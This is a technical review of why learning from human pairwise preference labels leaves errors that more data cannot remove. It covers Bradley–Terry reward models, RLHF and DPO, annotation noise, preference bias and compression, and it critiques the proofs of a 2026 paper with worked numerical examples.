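# Sources of irreducible error when learning only from human pairwise preference labels

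## How models learn from pairwise labels, and what makes an error irreducible

A pairwise preference label records which of two outputs for the same prompt a person picked as better. Developers train AI systems on large collections of these labels as a substitute for a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as "be helpful". The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

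RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision in late 2026, places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference labels mostly shape style and other qualities that programs can't check. In many popular datasets, a strong language model now makes the choice instead of a person, though the same loss function works for both kinds of label.

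Human comparisons are imperfect, and collecting more of them removes some of the resulting errors but not others. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) attributes the errors that remain to three sources: annotation noise, preference bias and semantic distortion.

### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Suppose the prompt asks whether cooked rice will keep overnight. Answer A says in two sentences that it will if you cool it quickly and put it in the fridge. Answer B is longer and friendlier and includes a reheating tip, but it advises leaving the pot on the counter until morning. A labeller reads both and picks A.

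OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the standard method for collecting such choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings on some 33,000 prompts. Each labeller ranked four to nine answers at a time, so a single ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are highly correlated, and when the team shuffled all the comparisons together as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data.

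Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The score gap equals the log-odds of choosing A. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1.39 means that 80% of choices go to A, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do.

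The reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score, in place of the next word. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model initially scores the friendlier text higher, giving A 0.4 and B 1.2. It gives the labeller's actual choice, A, a probability of 31%, for a loss of 1.17. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 69% and the loss 0.37. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the score gap is the probability the model gave to the response the labeller rejected, 0.69 in the first case and 0.31 in the second, so surprising labels move the scores most.

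If many people judge the same pair and a share p of them choose A, the average loss for a score gap d is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when the predicted frequency σ(d) equals p. If 80% choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. Even unlimited labels give only the exact choice frequency for each pair that people compare, so whether an error is irreducible depends on whether those frequencies contain the information needed to correct it.

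The last step trains the policy, the model that writes the answers. Reinforcement learning raises the policy's average score minus a KL penalty, which is a weight λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

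π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often and the score gap is 1.39, the trained policy writes A four times as often as B at λ = 1, sixteen times as often at λ = 0.5, and about a million times as often at λ = 0.1. Getting the order of two answers right is therefore no guarantee that the policy always gives the better one.

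Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives the score as λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the logistic loss and trains the policy directly. In the idealised setting of *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), where a policy can represent any distribution over answers, DPO and RLHF are equivalent, so switching to DPO does not correct a fault in the labels.

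### Scores have no zero point

DPO can ignore the term that depends only on the prompt because Bradley–Terry scores have no absolute level. Take any function f(x) of the prompt and add it to the score of every answer to that prompt. The gap becomes

(r(x, A) + f(x)) − (r(x, B) + f(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

so every choice probability stays the same, and so does the loss on any dataset whatsoever. Scores of 0.4 and 1.2 are indistinguishable from scores of 100.4 and 101.2.

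Adding the constant f(x) doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, exp(f(x)/λ), which Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general result. Developers therefore choose the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, while Gaikwad (2025) makes the scores sum to zero in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*.

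A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind observed would determine it uniquely. If Bradley–Terry holds, the score gaps between answers to the same prompt are identifiable when a chain of comparisons connects those answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that when the answers are connected this way and some set of scores fits the choice frequencies, those scores are unique up to an additive constant. If labellers compare A with B and C with D but never compare an answer from one pair with an answer from the other, each pair has its own free constant, so the labels don't determine whether A scores higher than C. A neural reward model will still score all four answers, but its ranking of A against C then depends on generalisation from other text.

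The labels also cannot establish that the winner is good, since the better of two dangerous answers about rice still wins its comparison. Even unlimited data can therefore leave something undetermined, but this is harmful only when the undetermined part affects what the developer wanted.

### The latent target and the error floor

The latent target is the quality that the developer wanted the labels to measure, which the learner never observes directly. In the rice example, it might be whether following the advice is safe. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) draws on the statistics of measurement error to treat human labels in general as noisy readings of a latent truth. It splits the variation in these readings into parts due to the item, the annotator and the context.

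Rodriguez Dominguez allows the target to be any standard of evaluation that human supervision does not fully reveal, not only an objective fact. But error is undefined until someone specifies that standard. In the InstructGPT project, labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user when they produced the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A reward model that reproduced the training preferences perfectly would have no error by the training standard, but possibly a good deal by the evaluation standard.

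With a target in hand, let R(f) be the average loss of a model f measured against it. For pairs of answers, a natural choice is the share of pairs in which f puts the worse answer on top. Let F be the class of models that training could produce. Then

excess risk of f = R(f) − min R(g), over all g in F.

If the best model in the class gets 3% of pairs wrong and the trained model gets 8% wrong, the excess risk is 5 percentage points. The remaining 3 points come from the limits of the model class, and better labels would not reduce them.

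An error floor is the excess risk that remains with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. This definition assumes that all the labels come from the same kinds of people, answering the same question with the same information. Giving these people a search engine or an extra hour changes the measurement and may change the floor.

### Three different errors

"Error" can mean a failure to predict the next label, a mistake about the target made with the available data, or a mistake about the target that would remain even with unlimited data. Only the last is irreducible. Reported reward-model accuracy usually measures label prediction, so it is easy to misread as accuracy about the target.

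Suppose every labeller knows which answer is better but records the wrong one at random 20% of the time. A model that ranks every pair correctly makes no errors about which answer is better, but it will still disagree with 20% of new labels. This label-prediction error comes entirely from the labellers' recording mistakes, so no amount of data will lower it.

By the same arithmetic, agreement between labellers can understate how accurately a model could predict their choices. Two of these labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a perfect model would agree with each of them 80% of the time. In the InstructGPT data, training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In cross-validation, reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers from their own training groups and 69.6% of choices by labellers from groups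 left out of training. If labellers judge independently, 72.6% agreement is compatible with a ceiling on prediction accuracy anywhere from 72.6% (some pairs unanimous, the rest coin flips) to about 84% (every pair equally hard). The reward models may therefore have been almost perfect predictors of labels or more than ten points short. In either case, these figures don't measure how well the models tracked a target such as truthfulness.

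Finite data adds its own errors. In the example with random slips, a learner that treats each pair separately and has one label per pair gets about 20% of the pairs wrong. With eleven labels per pair and a majority vote, it gets about 1.2% wrong. The error rate goes to zero as labels accumulate, so this kind of error is reducible. Gölz and colleagues also separate it from irreducible error. Their headline results describe the loss that remains as the number of comparisons goes to infinity, and separate bounds describe how fast a finite sample approaches that limit.

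The example would have irreducible error if we changed it so that, on one pair in ten, the worse answer is longer and 70% of labellers choose it because they like long answers. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of that 70%, so the learner would become confident in the wrong answer on those pairs.

| | Random slips only | Random slips, with a shared lean on one pair in ten |
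|---|---|---|
| Highest possible agreement with a new label | 80% | 79% |
| Target error with one label per pair | 20% | 25% |
| Target error with unlimited labels | 0% | 10% |

If the model class contains a perfect ranker, all of that 10% is irreducible error, yet the highest achievable label accuracy drops by only one percentage point. A model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with only 75% of the labels in the right-hand column (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3), while one that has learned the preference for length agrees with 79%. A developer who keeps whichever model best predicts held-out labels will therefore discard the correct one.

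Xing likewise argues that a Bradley–Terry fit can converge to a wrong result "with unlimited data and no optimization pressure", before any policy has begun to exploit the reward model. A good fit does not rule out this error, because Bradley–Terry scores can exactly represent some biases that labelers share, such as a consistent preference for familiar formats.

### Noise, bias and lost meaning

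Rodriguez Dominguez names three sources of irreducible error, all of which occur in a cake contest where visitors taste two cakes and vote for the better-tasting one. The latent target in this contest is taste. Annotation noise is variation in labels that averages to zero over repeated, independent judgements, as when a visitor accidentally ticks the wrong box. Preference bias is a consistent lean towards features outside the latent target, as when most visitors favour the cake with the prettier icing. Semantic distortion is a loss of meaning when different states of the latent target produce the same label. For example, a vote for the chocolate cake looks the same whether the visitor found it slightly better or the best thing they had eaten all year.

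Rodriguez Dominguez calls the last two "preference distortion" and "semantic compression", and writes the floor as a sum of three parts, one for each source. The random slips above don't fit that sum well, because they made a fifth of the labels wrong but added nothing to the floor.

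## The claim that the floor has three parts, and whether it follows

Rodriguez Dominguez's theory, published in February 2026, treats human labels as a channel that carries information from the latent target to the learner. A bigger model, more computing power or more labels of the same kind can't recover information that the channel doesn't carry. This part is sound, but the main theorem assumes the error floor it is meant to establish, and none of the proofs shows that the floor is a sum of three parts.

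### A label as the target plus three errors

The theory starts from an input X, such as a prompt with two answers, and a latent target Y* = f*(X), where f* is a fixed but unknown function. A person's label S is random, and its distribution may depend on both X and Y*. For targets that are numbers, Rodriguez Dominguez writes the label as

S = Y* + e + b(X) + (q(Y*) − Y*).

Here e is annotation noise with mean zero, b(X) is preference bias, and q is a compression that may map several values of the target Y* to one. Since the Y* terms outside q cancel, the formula reduces to S = q(Y*) + b(X) + e.

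Suppose the target is an answer's quality on a scale from 0 to 10. Labellers mentally sort answers into poor, middling and excellent, worth 0, 5 and 10 points, and then add a point for a friendly tone. Friendly answers of quality 4 and quality 6 both count as middling, so the ratings of each will scatter around 5 + 1 = 6.

Rodriguez Dominguez calls this equation heuristic and says the theorems do not rely on it. Pairwise labels fit it badly. If the target is 1 when answer A is better and 0 when B is, and labellers pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, the average label is 0.8 when A is better and 0.2 when B is. The errors pull the average towards the middle, so they do not have mean zero. Still, this equation is the only place where the paper defines all three sources mathematically, so any argument that they add up has to start from it.

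### The Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem

Let R(f) be the loss of a model f against the latent target, as before, and let R_H(f) be its average loss against the human labels. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. All the information about the target that is available in training comes through the human labels.
2. Training succeeds in the limit. As labels accumulate, R_H of the trained model approaches the lowest value that any model in the class can reach.
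3. The models that minimise R_H differ from those that minimise R, and γ, the smallest excess risk among the minimisers of R_H, is greater than zero.

The conclusion is that the trained model's excess risk stays at or above γ in the limit.

In the proof, Assumption 2 ensures that training drives R_H down to its minimum. A regularity condition ensures that any model the training sequence settles on is a minimiser of R_H. Every such model has an excess risk of at least γ by Assumption 3. Lower semicontinuity rules out a sequence of models with low excess risk converging to one with high excess risk, so the trained models' excess risk cannot stay below γ.

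Each step of the proof is valid, but Assumption 3 already states the conclusion, that the gap is positive. The proof doesn't show that imperfect human labels create such a gap, which would have been the hard part. It also never uses Assumption 1, which concerns where the information comes from.

The theorem also covers gaps unrelated to human error. Suppose every label is perfect, the target is 1 on 40% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the model class contains only constants. If R is squared error, the best constant is 0.4, with a loss of 0.24. A developer who trains with absolute error instead will get the constant 0, with a squared loss of 0.40. The excess risk of 0.16 persists with unlimited labels and meets all three assumptions, so this learner is "human-bounded" by the paper's definition.

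Assumption 3 also contains a slip. The paper infers that γ > 0 because the two sets of minimisers differ, but two sets can differ and still overlap. For example, labellers who can't run code might pick each of two programs half the time, even though one has a hidden bug. A model that ranks the working program higher and a model that ranks the buggy one higher can fit these labels equally well. Both minimise R_H, and since one of them is right, γ is zero. The theorem then guarantees no floor, even though the labels give no evidence for which model is right. We should expect such ties when labels lose information, which is the case the theory is about.

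Rodriguez Dominguez introduces the theorem with the broader claim that a positive floor appears whenever the labels are not "sufficient" for the target, meaning they don't carry all the information about it. The random slips described earlier are a counterexample, since each label carries incomplete information but the ranking floor is zero. The floor can also be positive when the labels are sufficient. If every rating is exactly one point too high, the ratings carry complete information about quality, but a model fitted to them will still be one point too high however much data it gets.

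### The six versions of the bound

The paper derives a floor in six mathematical frameworks and treats their agreement as evidence that the limit is structural.

| Framework | Main assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Operator theory | Training converges to the input–output map T_H that human labels induce, which differs from the true map T* | The distance to the true map tends to ‖T_H − T*‖ |
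| PAC-Bayes (guarantees for models drawn at random from a learned distribution) | Every model that minimises the label loss is worse on the target by at least a fixed amount | The average excess risk is at least that amount |
| Information theory | A label carries less information than accurate prediction needs | The average error stays above the achievable minimum |
| Causal inference | Two values of the target produce the same label distribution | No estimator can tell the two values apart |
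| Category theory | Two tasks with different evaluations have the same human representation | The error on one of them is at least half the difference |
| RLHF with a biased utility | The bias varies between policies | The policy that is best by human judgement has lower true utility |

The six versions express two ideas. In the operator, PAC-Bayes and RLHF versions, the learner pursues the wrong objective, while in the others the labels no longer contain the answer.

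The operator and PAC-Bayes versions mostly restate Assumption 3 in new notation. The operator version also requires the excess risk to grow at least in proportion to the distance between the two maps, but its theorem assumes a Lipschitz condition, which gives only an upper bound on that growth.

**The information-theoretic bound.** Mutual information I(U; V) measures how many bits of uncertainty about U disappear, on average, when someone learns V. If the trained parameters Θ depend on the target only through the labels, then

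I(Y*; Θ) ≤ I(Y*; S) = C.

Let N(D) be the smallest number of bits that can describe the target with an average error of D, which textbooks call the rate–distortion function. A model with average error D needs at least N(D) bits, so N(D) ≤ C, and therefore

D ≥ N⁻¹(C).

For a yes-or-no target with even odds, N(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). A label that is wrong 30% of the time carries C = 1 − h(0.3) ≈ 0.12 bits, so the bound gives D ≥ 0.3, which is correct for someone who guesses from a single label.

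However, the chain of inequalities leaves out the input. When a trained model receives a new prompt, its parameters are already fixed and independent of that prompt's Y*, so I(Y*; Θ) = 0. Read literally, the bound then implies that a trained model can do no better than guessing. Real models do better because they combine their parameters with the prompt. Making the unknown function f* the target and the whole dataset the signal repairs the argument, but then C can grow with the number of labels.

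**The causal bound.** Suppose that for every input x in some set A with positive probability, two different target values y₁ and y₂ satisfy

P(S | x, y₁) = P(S | x, y₂).

Labels then give no reason to prefer y₁ to y₂. If y₁ is correct with probability p, then

error on A ≥ min(p, 1 − p).

At p = 0.7, the best guess is wrong 30% of the time. If A covers a tenth of all inputs, that adds three percentage points to the overall error.

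This version comes closest to a real result, but whether the bound holds depends on what p means. In the paper's set-up, the target is a fixed function of x, so p is either 0 or 1. If the right answer instead varied at random for the same x, even a model trained on perfect labels would make this error, so the excess risk would be zero. The bound holds if p represents uncertainty about which fixed target is correct.

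**The category-theoretic bound.** Let F_H(c) be the form in which humans can represent a task c, and let L(c) be its true evaluation. If F_H(c₁) = F_H(c₂) but L(c₁) ≠ L(c₂), a predictor that sees only the human representation must give both tasks the same value, so on at least one of them

error ≥ ½ |L(c₁) − L(c₂)|.

In the rating example, qualities 4 and 6 both compress to 5, so a predictor given only the 5 must be at least one point off for one of them. This is correct, but it needs no category theory, only the fact that a function can't give two outputs for one input. The argument also bounds the larger of the two errors, not the average. If only one answer in a hundred has quality 4 and the rest have quality 6, predicting 6 every time gives an average error of 0.02 points.

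In the RLHF bound, the human-aligned utility of a policy π is U_H(π) = U*(π) + B(π), the true utility plus a bias. According to Theorem 7, whenever B is not constant, the policy that maximises U_H has strictly lower true utility than the best policy. This is false as stated. Suppose U* is not constant and B = U*. Then B is not constant either, but U_H = 2U*, so the same policy maximises both U_H and U*.

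The policy that maximises U_H must have at least as much bias as the truly best policy, if the two have equal true utility. The proof then wrongly derives the opposite inequality "by symmetry". There is no symmetry, because U* and U_H play different roles.

The problem also arises in realistic cases. Suppose answer A is worth 10 and answer B is worth 7, and labellers give B two extra points for its friendly tone. A still wins by 10 to 9. A bonus of four points would put B ahead, and the user would get an answer worth three points less. If a policy always picks the highest-scoring answer, bias does harm only when it is big enough to change the winner. A KL penalty, which Theorem 7 doesn't include, makes the policy more sensitive to bias. With λ = 1 and a starting policy that writes both answers equally often, the two-point bonus makes the trained policy write A about 2.7 times as often as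 B, when it should write A about 20 times as often.

For all six frameworks, Rodriguez Dominguez writes the floor as

γ = γ_noise + γ_pref + γ_sem.

The category-theoretic proof produces γ_sem, but no proof produces either of the other two terms. No proof defines γ_noise or shows that the three terms add up to the floor. The paper leaves estimating γ_pref and γ_sem on real datasets to future work.

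### What unlimited labels leave under squared loss

The additive label model is simple enough to check the sum by hand. Write d(x) = q(f*(x)) − f*(x) for the compression error on input x. For a given x, the target, the bias and the compression error are all fixed, and only the noise varies from one label to the next. The average label is therefore

m(x) = f*(x) + b(x) + d(x).

If a model predicts f(x), its expected squared difference from a new label is

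E[(f(x) − S)² | x] = (f(x) − m(x))² + Var(e | x).

Training can only reduce the first term. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough model class, the model learns f(x) = m(x), so its excess risk on the target is

E[(m(X) − f*(X))²] = E[(b + d)²] = E[b²] + E[d²] + 2E[bd].

The noise has dropped out entirely, and bias and compression come with a cross term that can be positive or negative. In the rating example, this makes a large difference:

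| True quality of a friendly answer | Bias b | Compression error d | Average label | Squared error with unlimited labels | b² + d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If every answer has quality 6, the two errors cancel and there is no floor. If every answer has quality 4, they reinforce each other, and the floor is twice what the sum predicts. With equal numbers of both, the cross term averages to zero and the floor is 2, as the sum predicts. Adding the bias and compression terms is therefore correct when E[bd] = 0, but nothing in the theory guarantees this. For example, labellers who can't tell a good answer from an excellent one might well rely more on tone, and their bias would then depend on the differences in quality they missed.

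Because of the cross term, correcting one source of error can make a model worse while the other remains. For example, if a developer removed the friendliness bonus from the ratings of quality-6 answers, the average label would fall to 5 and the squared error would rise from 0 to 1.

Noise still matters for finite samples. If its variance is 4, it adds 4/n to the expected squared error of the average of n independent ratings of one answer. For a quality-4 answer, the total is 8 with one rating and 4.04 with a hundred, and it approaches 4 as the number of ratings grows.

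Noise also adds to another quantity in the paper, the "bias functional" B_H(f) = R_H(f) − R(f). Under squared loss, a noise variance of 4 raises this difference by 4 for every model. This doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, so the added 4 does not carry over to the floor. Confusing the two quantities could easily put a noise term in the sum.

For pairwise labels, whether labeling mistakes leave an error that more labels can't remove depends on the loss. Suppose A is better than B, but labelers mistakenly choose B 20% of the time. The share of labels favoring A then converges to 0.8. If the true value is 1, this estimate has a squared error of 0.04 however many labels are collected. The ranking is still correct, because 0.8 is above 0.5.

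### Why little information per label is not a floor

A yes-or-no question takes one bit to settle, and a label with 30% random flips carries only about 0.12 bits. But several independent labels on the same pair carry more information together. A majority vote is wrong 30% of the time with one label, 7.8% with 11 labels and 0.14% with 51.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, set out the general rule. If the labels S₁, …, Sₙ are independent once the target V is fixed, then

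I(V; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ I(V; S₁) + … + I(V; Sₙ).

The limit on the total information thus rises with every label. One of their applications is group testing, where someone looks for k defective items among p by testing pools of items, and each test result flips with probability ε. When p is large, any method that almost always finds the exact set needs about

n ≥ k log(p/k) / (log 2 − H₂(ε))

tests, where H₂ is the function h from above in natural-log units and the denominator is the capacity of one test. For 10 defective items among 1,000, the formula gives about 66 tests without flips and 560 with 30% flips. The flips make the search more than eight times as expensive, but they don't make it impossible. Scarlett and Cevher note that maximum-likelihood decoding matches this bound when defective items are rare enough.

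Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, nevertheless derives a floor from limited capacity. In this model, a person's latent values first turn into an internal judgement and then into visible feedback. The capacity C is the smaller of two limits, one on how much information about the values reaches the judgement and the other on how much of the judgement reaches the feedback. Suppose there are M equally likely targets. Each has its own best action, with a loss of at most ε, and any action that fails to identify the true target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. Fano's inequality, which turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate, then gives

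risk ≥ (ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + log 2) / log M),

or zero if the expression is negative. With 1,024 possible targets, a loss of 1 for any wrong guess and 0 for the right one, and one bit of feedback, the risk is at least 1 − (1 + 1)/10 = 80%.

The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". The bound is correct for the problem it describes. But in that problem the learner sees one piece of feedback about a target and must then choose an action, and the next piece of feedback comes with a newly drawn target. Scarlett and Cevher work through the version with n binary observations of a single fixed target and get

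error ≥ 1 − (n + 1) / log₂ M.

With the same 1,024 targets, this gives 80% for one observation, 40% for five, and no constraint for nine or more. In the part of Cao's paper on upper bounds, the limit on total information does grow with the number of examples m, but the number of targets to be learned grows too.

Cao's floor would apply to an assistant that must guess what a new user wants from a single thumbs-up. Labels from other people can show which preferences are common, but not which ones this user has. The formula sets no floor on error when a developer gathers thousands of labels about one shared standard.

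Cao also gives an upper bound on the risk that depends on the same capacity. The bound includes a complexity term, √(KL / 2m), and limited capacity keeps KL to at most roughly mC. Substituting this limit gives √(C/2) however large m is, or about 0.59 for one-bit labels on a loss scale from 0 to 1. That is a weak guarantee, though it doesn't mean the true risk is high. The paper doesn't measure the capacity of any real labeller, which Cao lists as a priority for future work.

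### When the labels do leave a floor

Collecting more labels doesn't help distinguish two possible targets that produce identical label distributions. Scarlett and Cevher show that the information in a label is at most the largest KL divergence between the label distributions that different targets would produce. If those distributions are identical, the divergence is zero, so each label carries zero bits about which target is correct.

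Suppose targets t₁ and t₂ give the same distribution over everything the learner can observe. The learner then produces the same models with the same probabilities under both targets. Suppose also that the targets require different behaviour, in the sense that every model has an excess risk of at least δ under one target or the other. Any model's two excess risks then add up to at least δ, and so do their averages over the models the learner might produce. The average excess risk therefore has a floor of δ/2 under at least one of the targets, however many labels the learner has.

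In the two-program example, t₁ is that the first program works and t₂ is that the second does. Any fixed ranking is completely wrong under one of them, so δ = 1, and no learner can guarantee an error rate below 50%, the error rate of a coin flip.

It matters that the two targets call for different behaviour. The free constant in Bradley–Terry scores, for instance, creates no floor.

Ordinary training can also fail when the targets are distinguishable. If every rating is one point too high, each possible quality still gives a different average rating, so a learner given the size of the error could subtract it, but a learner that simply fits the ratings will keep it. There are therefore two floors, one for a learner that takes the labels at face value and another, never higher, for the best possible learner. The Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem concerns the face-value floor, while the causal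 and category-theoretic bounds concern the floor for the best possible learner. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), which studies how to spend a limited budget on direct labels and preference judgements, also identifies a setting in which any method that uses only preference data is inconsistent, meaning it fails to converge to the right value as data accumulate.

For classification, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, come close to calculating both floors. Their "relative signal strength" measures how clearly noisy labels point to the right class. For a choice between two answers it is

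max{ (s − ½) / (t − ½), 0 },

where t is the probability that A is really better and s is the probability that the label favours A. If A is certainly better and 80% of labels favour it, the strength is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If only 30% favour it, the strength is zero.

Let u be the share of inputs on which the signal is zero, and suppose the signal is reasonably strong on the rest. Zhu and colleagues prove that a learner that ignores the noise and fits the labels has an excess risk of at most u, plus a term that shrinks to zero as labels accumulate. They also prove that no learner can guarantee an excess risk below (1 − 1/K)u across all problems of this kind, where K is the number of classes. For pairwise choices, this bound is u/2. In the earlier example, where labellers favoured the worse answer on one pair in ten, the label-fitting learner's floor was 10%. No method could guarantee less than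 5% from the labels alone, because even a learner that knew which pairs were unreliable could only guess at random on them.

When the flips are random and symmetric, u is zero as long as the correct class remains the most common label. Zhu and colleagues tested how far this holds for real human mistakes, using CIFAR-10N, a set of small images that people sorted into ten categories. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong. They trained one simple classifier on clean labels and another on the noisy ones, compared their predictions, and conjectured that at most 4% of the images carry no signal. The classifier trained on noisy labels, which used image features from a model trained without any labels, still classified 95.7% of test images correctly.

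*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that when the error rate may depend on both the input and its true label, the best achievable worst-case risk has a lower bound proportional to the noise level. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it seems to be the opposite, because the worst case concentrates the errors on some of the pairs. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over the pairs, the majority label is right on every pair and the ranking floor is zero. If they all fall on a fifth of the pairs, half the labels on those pairs are wrong and the labels carry no signal there. If they fall on slightly fewer pairs, most labels on those pairs favour the worse answer, and a learner that fits the labels will get nearly 20% of all pairs wrong.

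## Annotation noise: when more labels remove it and when they do not

Labellers click the wrong button, get tired, and sometimes have to choose between two answers that are almost equally good. The resulting variation is annotation noise only if it averages out, and whether it does can depend as much on how a developer collects the labels as on how often labellers make mistakes.

Suppose careful labellers favour answer A over answer B 55% of the time, but 30% of judgements come from tired labellers who click whatever is on the left. If the interface puts A on the left at random half the time, the tired clicks are noise that favours neither answer. A's share of the labels is 0.7 × 55% + 15% = 53.5%, so A wins once there are enough labels. If the interface always puts A on the right, the tired clicks all go to B. A's share is then 0.7 × 55% = 38.5%, and more labels only make B's win more certain.

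When two answers are nearly tied, a labeller who picks either one may have made no mistake. How often labellers disagree also indicates how close the two answers are, which matters later for measuring strength of preference.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Researchers rarely know the right label, so they usually measure noise by giving the same pair to several people. If two labellers each pick the better answer with probability p, and their errors are independent, p follows from how often they agree:

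agreement = p² + (1 − p)², so p = ½(1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)).

The 68% agreement in the earlier example thus implies 80% accuracy, assuming the labellers do better than chance.

Many studies report a chance-corrected statistic instead. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two people order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways, so a τ of 0.15 means 57.5% agreement. Cohen's κ is (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), where "chance" is how often the two would agree if they chose independently, each picking each label at their usual rate.

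Agreement of about 73% is typical of early RLHF work. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other at that rate, and the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same rate among OpenAI researchers.

Professionals don't necessarily agree more. In *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 203 travel experts compared 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts per pair. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five professional designers compared posters, logos and other graphics from four image generators. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues also computed agreement for HPSv2, an older dataset of photo-style AI images.

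| Dataset | Agreement between two people | Accuracy of each, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 73% | 84% |
| TripScore, travel experts | 72% | 84% |
| HPSv2, images from the four best generators | 65% | 77% |
| TASTE, whether text matches the brief | 61% | 74% |
| TASTE, average of nine criteria | 58% | 69% |
| TASTE, colour harmony | 55% | 66% |

Qu and colleagues calculated the travel experts' accuracy with a version of the formula that allows three answers, because some judgements were ties.

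The last column is reliable only to the extent that labellers' errors are independent. In the earlier example where labellers also shared a lean towards long answers on one pair in ten, two of them agree 67% of the time. The formula converts this to 79% accuracy, but their true accuracy is 75%. In the extreme case, two people who make exactly the same mistakes on a fifth of the pairs agree 100% of the time and are 80% accurate. High agreement can therefore come from shared errors as well as from accuracy.

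Low agreement between annotators can come from slips or from differences in taste. Asking the same person twice separates the two, because someone who made a slip would probably choose differently the second time, while someone with unusual taste would choose the same way again. However, a person who remembers their first answer may just repeat it.

The TASTE data can partly substitute for repeated questions. For each prompt, a designer compared all six pairings of four images. A designer who has a fixed order of preference but slips on a share ε of comparisons will produce a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in a share ε(1 − ε) of all triples. The dataset contains 3,600 rankings with four triples each, so a slip rate of just 1% would produce about 140 cycles. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues found none. Either the designers hardly ever slipped, or the interface allowed them to remove contradictions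 by letting them continue until their ranking was settled. If they hardly ever slipped, their low agreement with each other comes mostly from differences in taste.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues argue that the designers share a weak common order, plus individual noise, rather than splitting into factions. Their evidence is that each panel's majority votes contain fewer cycles than random voting would produce. But if three designers share one order and the other two hold the reverse order, the three win every vote and there are no cycles. So the test can't rule out two camps, though it can detect many competing orders. In the panel that judged aesthetics, the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on all five criteria, which also suggests lasting individual differences.

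More judgements from the same five designers would reduce the effect of slips, but they would only give a more precise estimate of those five people's tastes. A developer who wants a better estimate of what designers in general prefer needs judgements from more designers.

### The price of random flips

Let p be the share of careful labellers who favour A, and let each label flip with probability ε, independently of everything else. A's share becomes

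p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If each label is flipped with probability ε, A's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so it shrinks but keeps its sign as long as ε is below one half. At ε = 20%, a 55% share for A becomes 53%, and unanimous support becomes 80%.

The smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Near an even split, the standard error of a share is about 1/(2√n). For A's lead to equal two standard errors, a developer needs 400 labels when the share is 55% and about 1,110 when it is 53%. In general the number of labels grows by a factor of

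1 / (1 − 2ε)²,

which is 2.8 at 20% flips, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

This factor applies to close calls. When careful labellers are unanimous, one clean label settles the matter, and with 20% flips a single label is wrong a fifth of the time. Three or more wrong votes out of five happen with probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

A majority vote of five annotators is thus wrong on about one pair in seventeen. Training a reward model doesn't require five votes on every pair, though, because the model can pool evidence from similar pairs.

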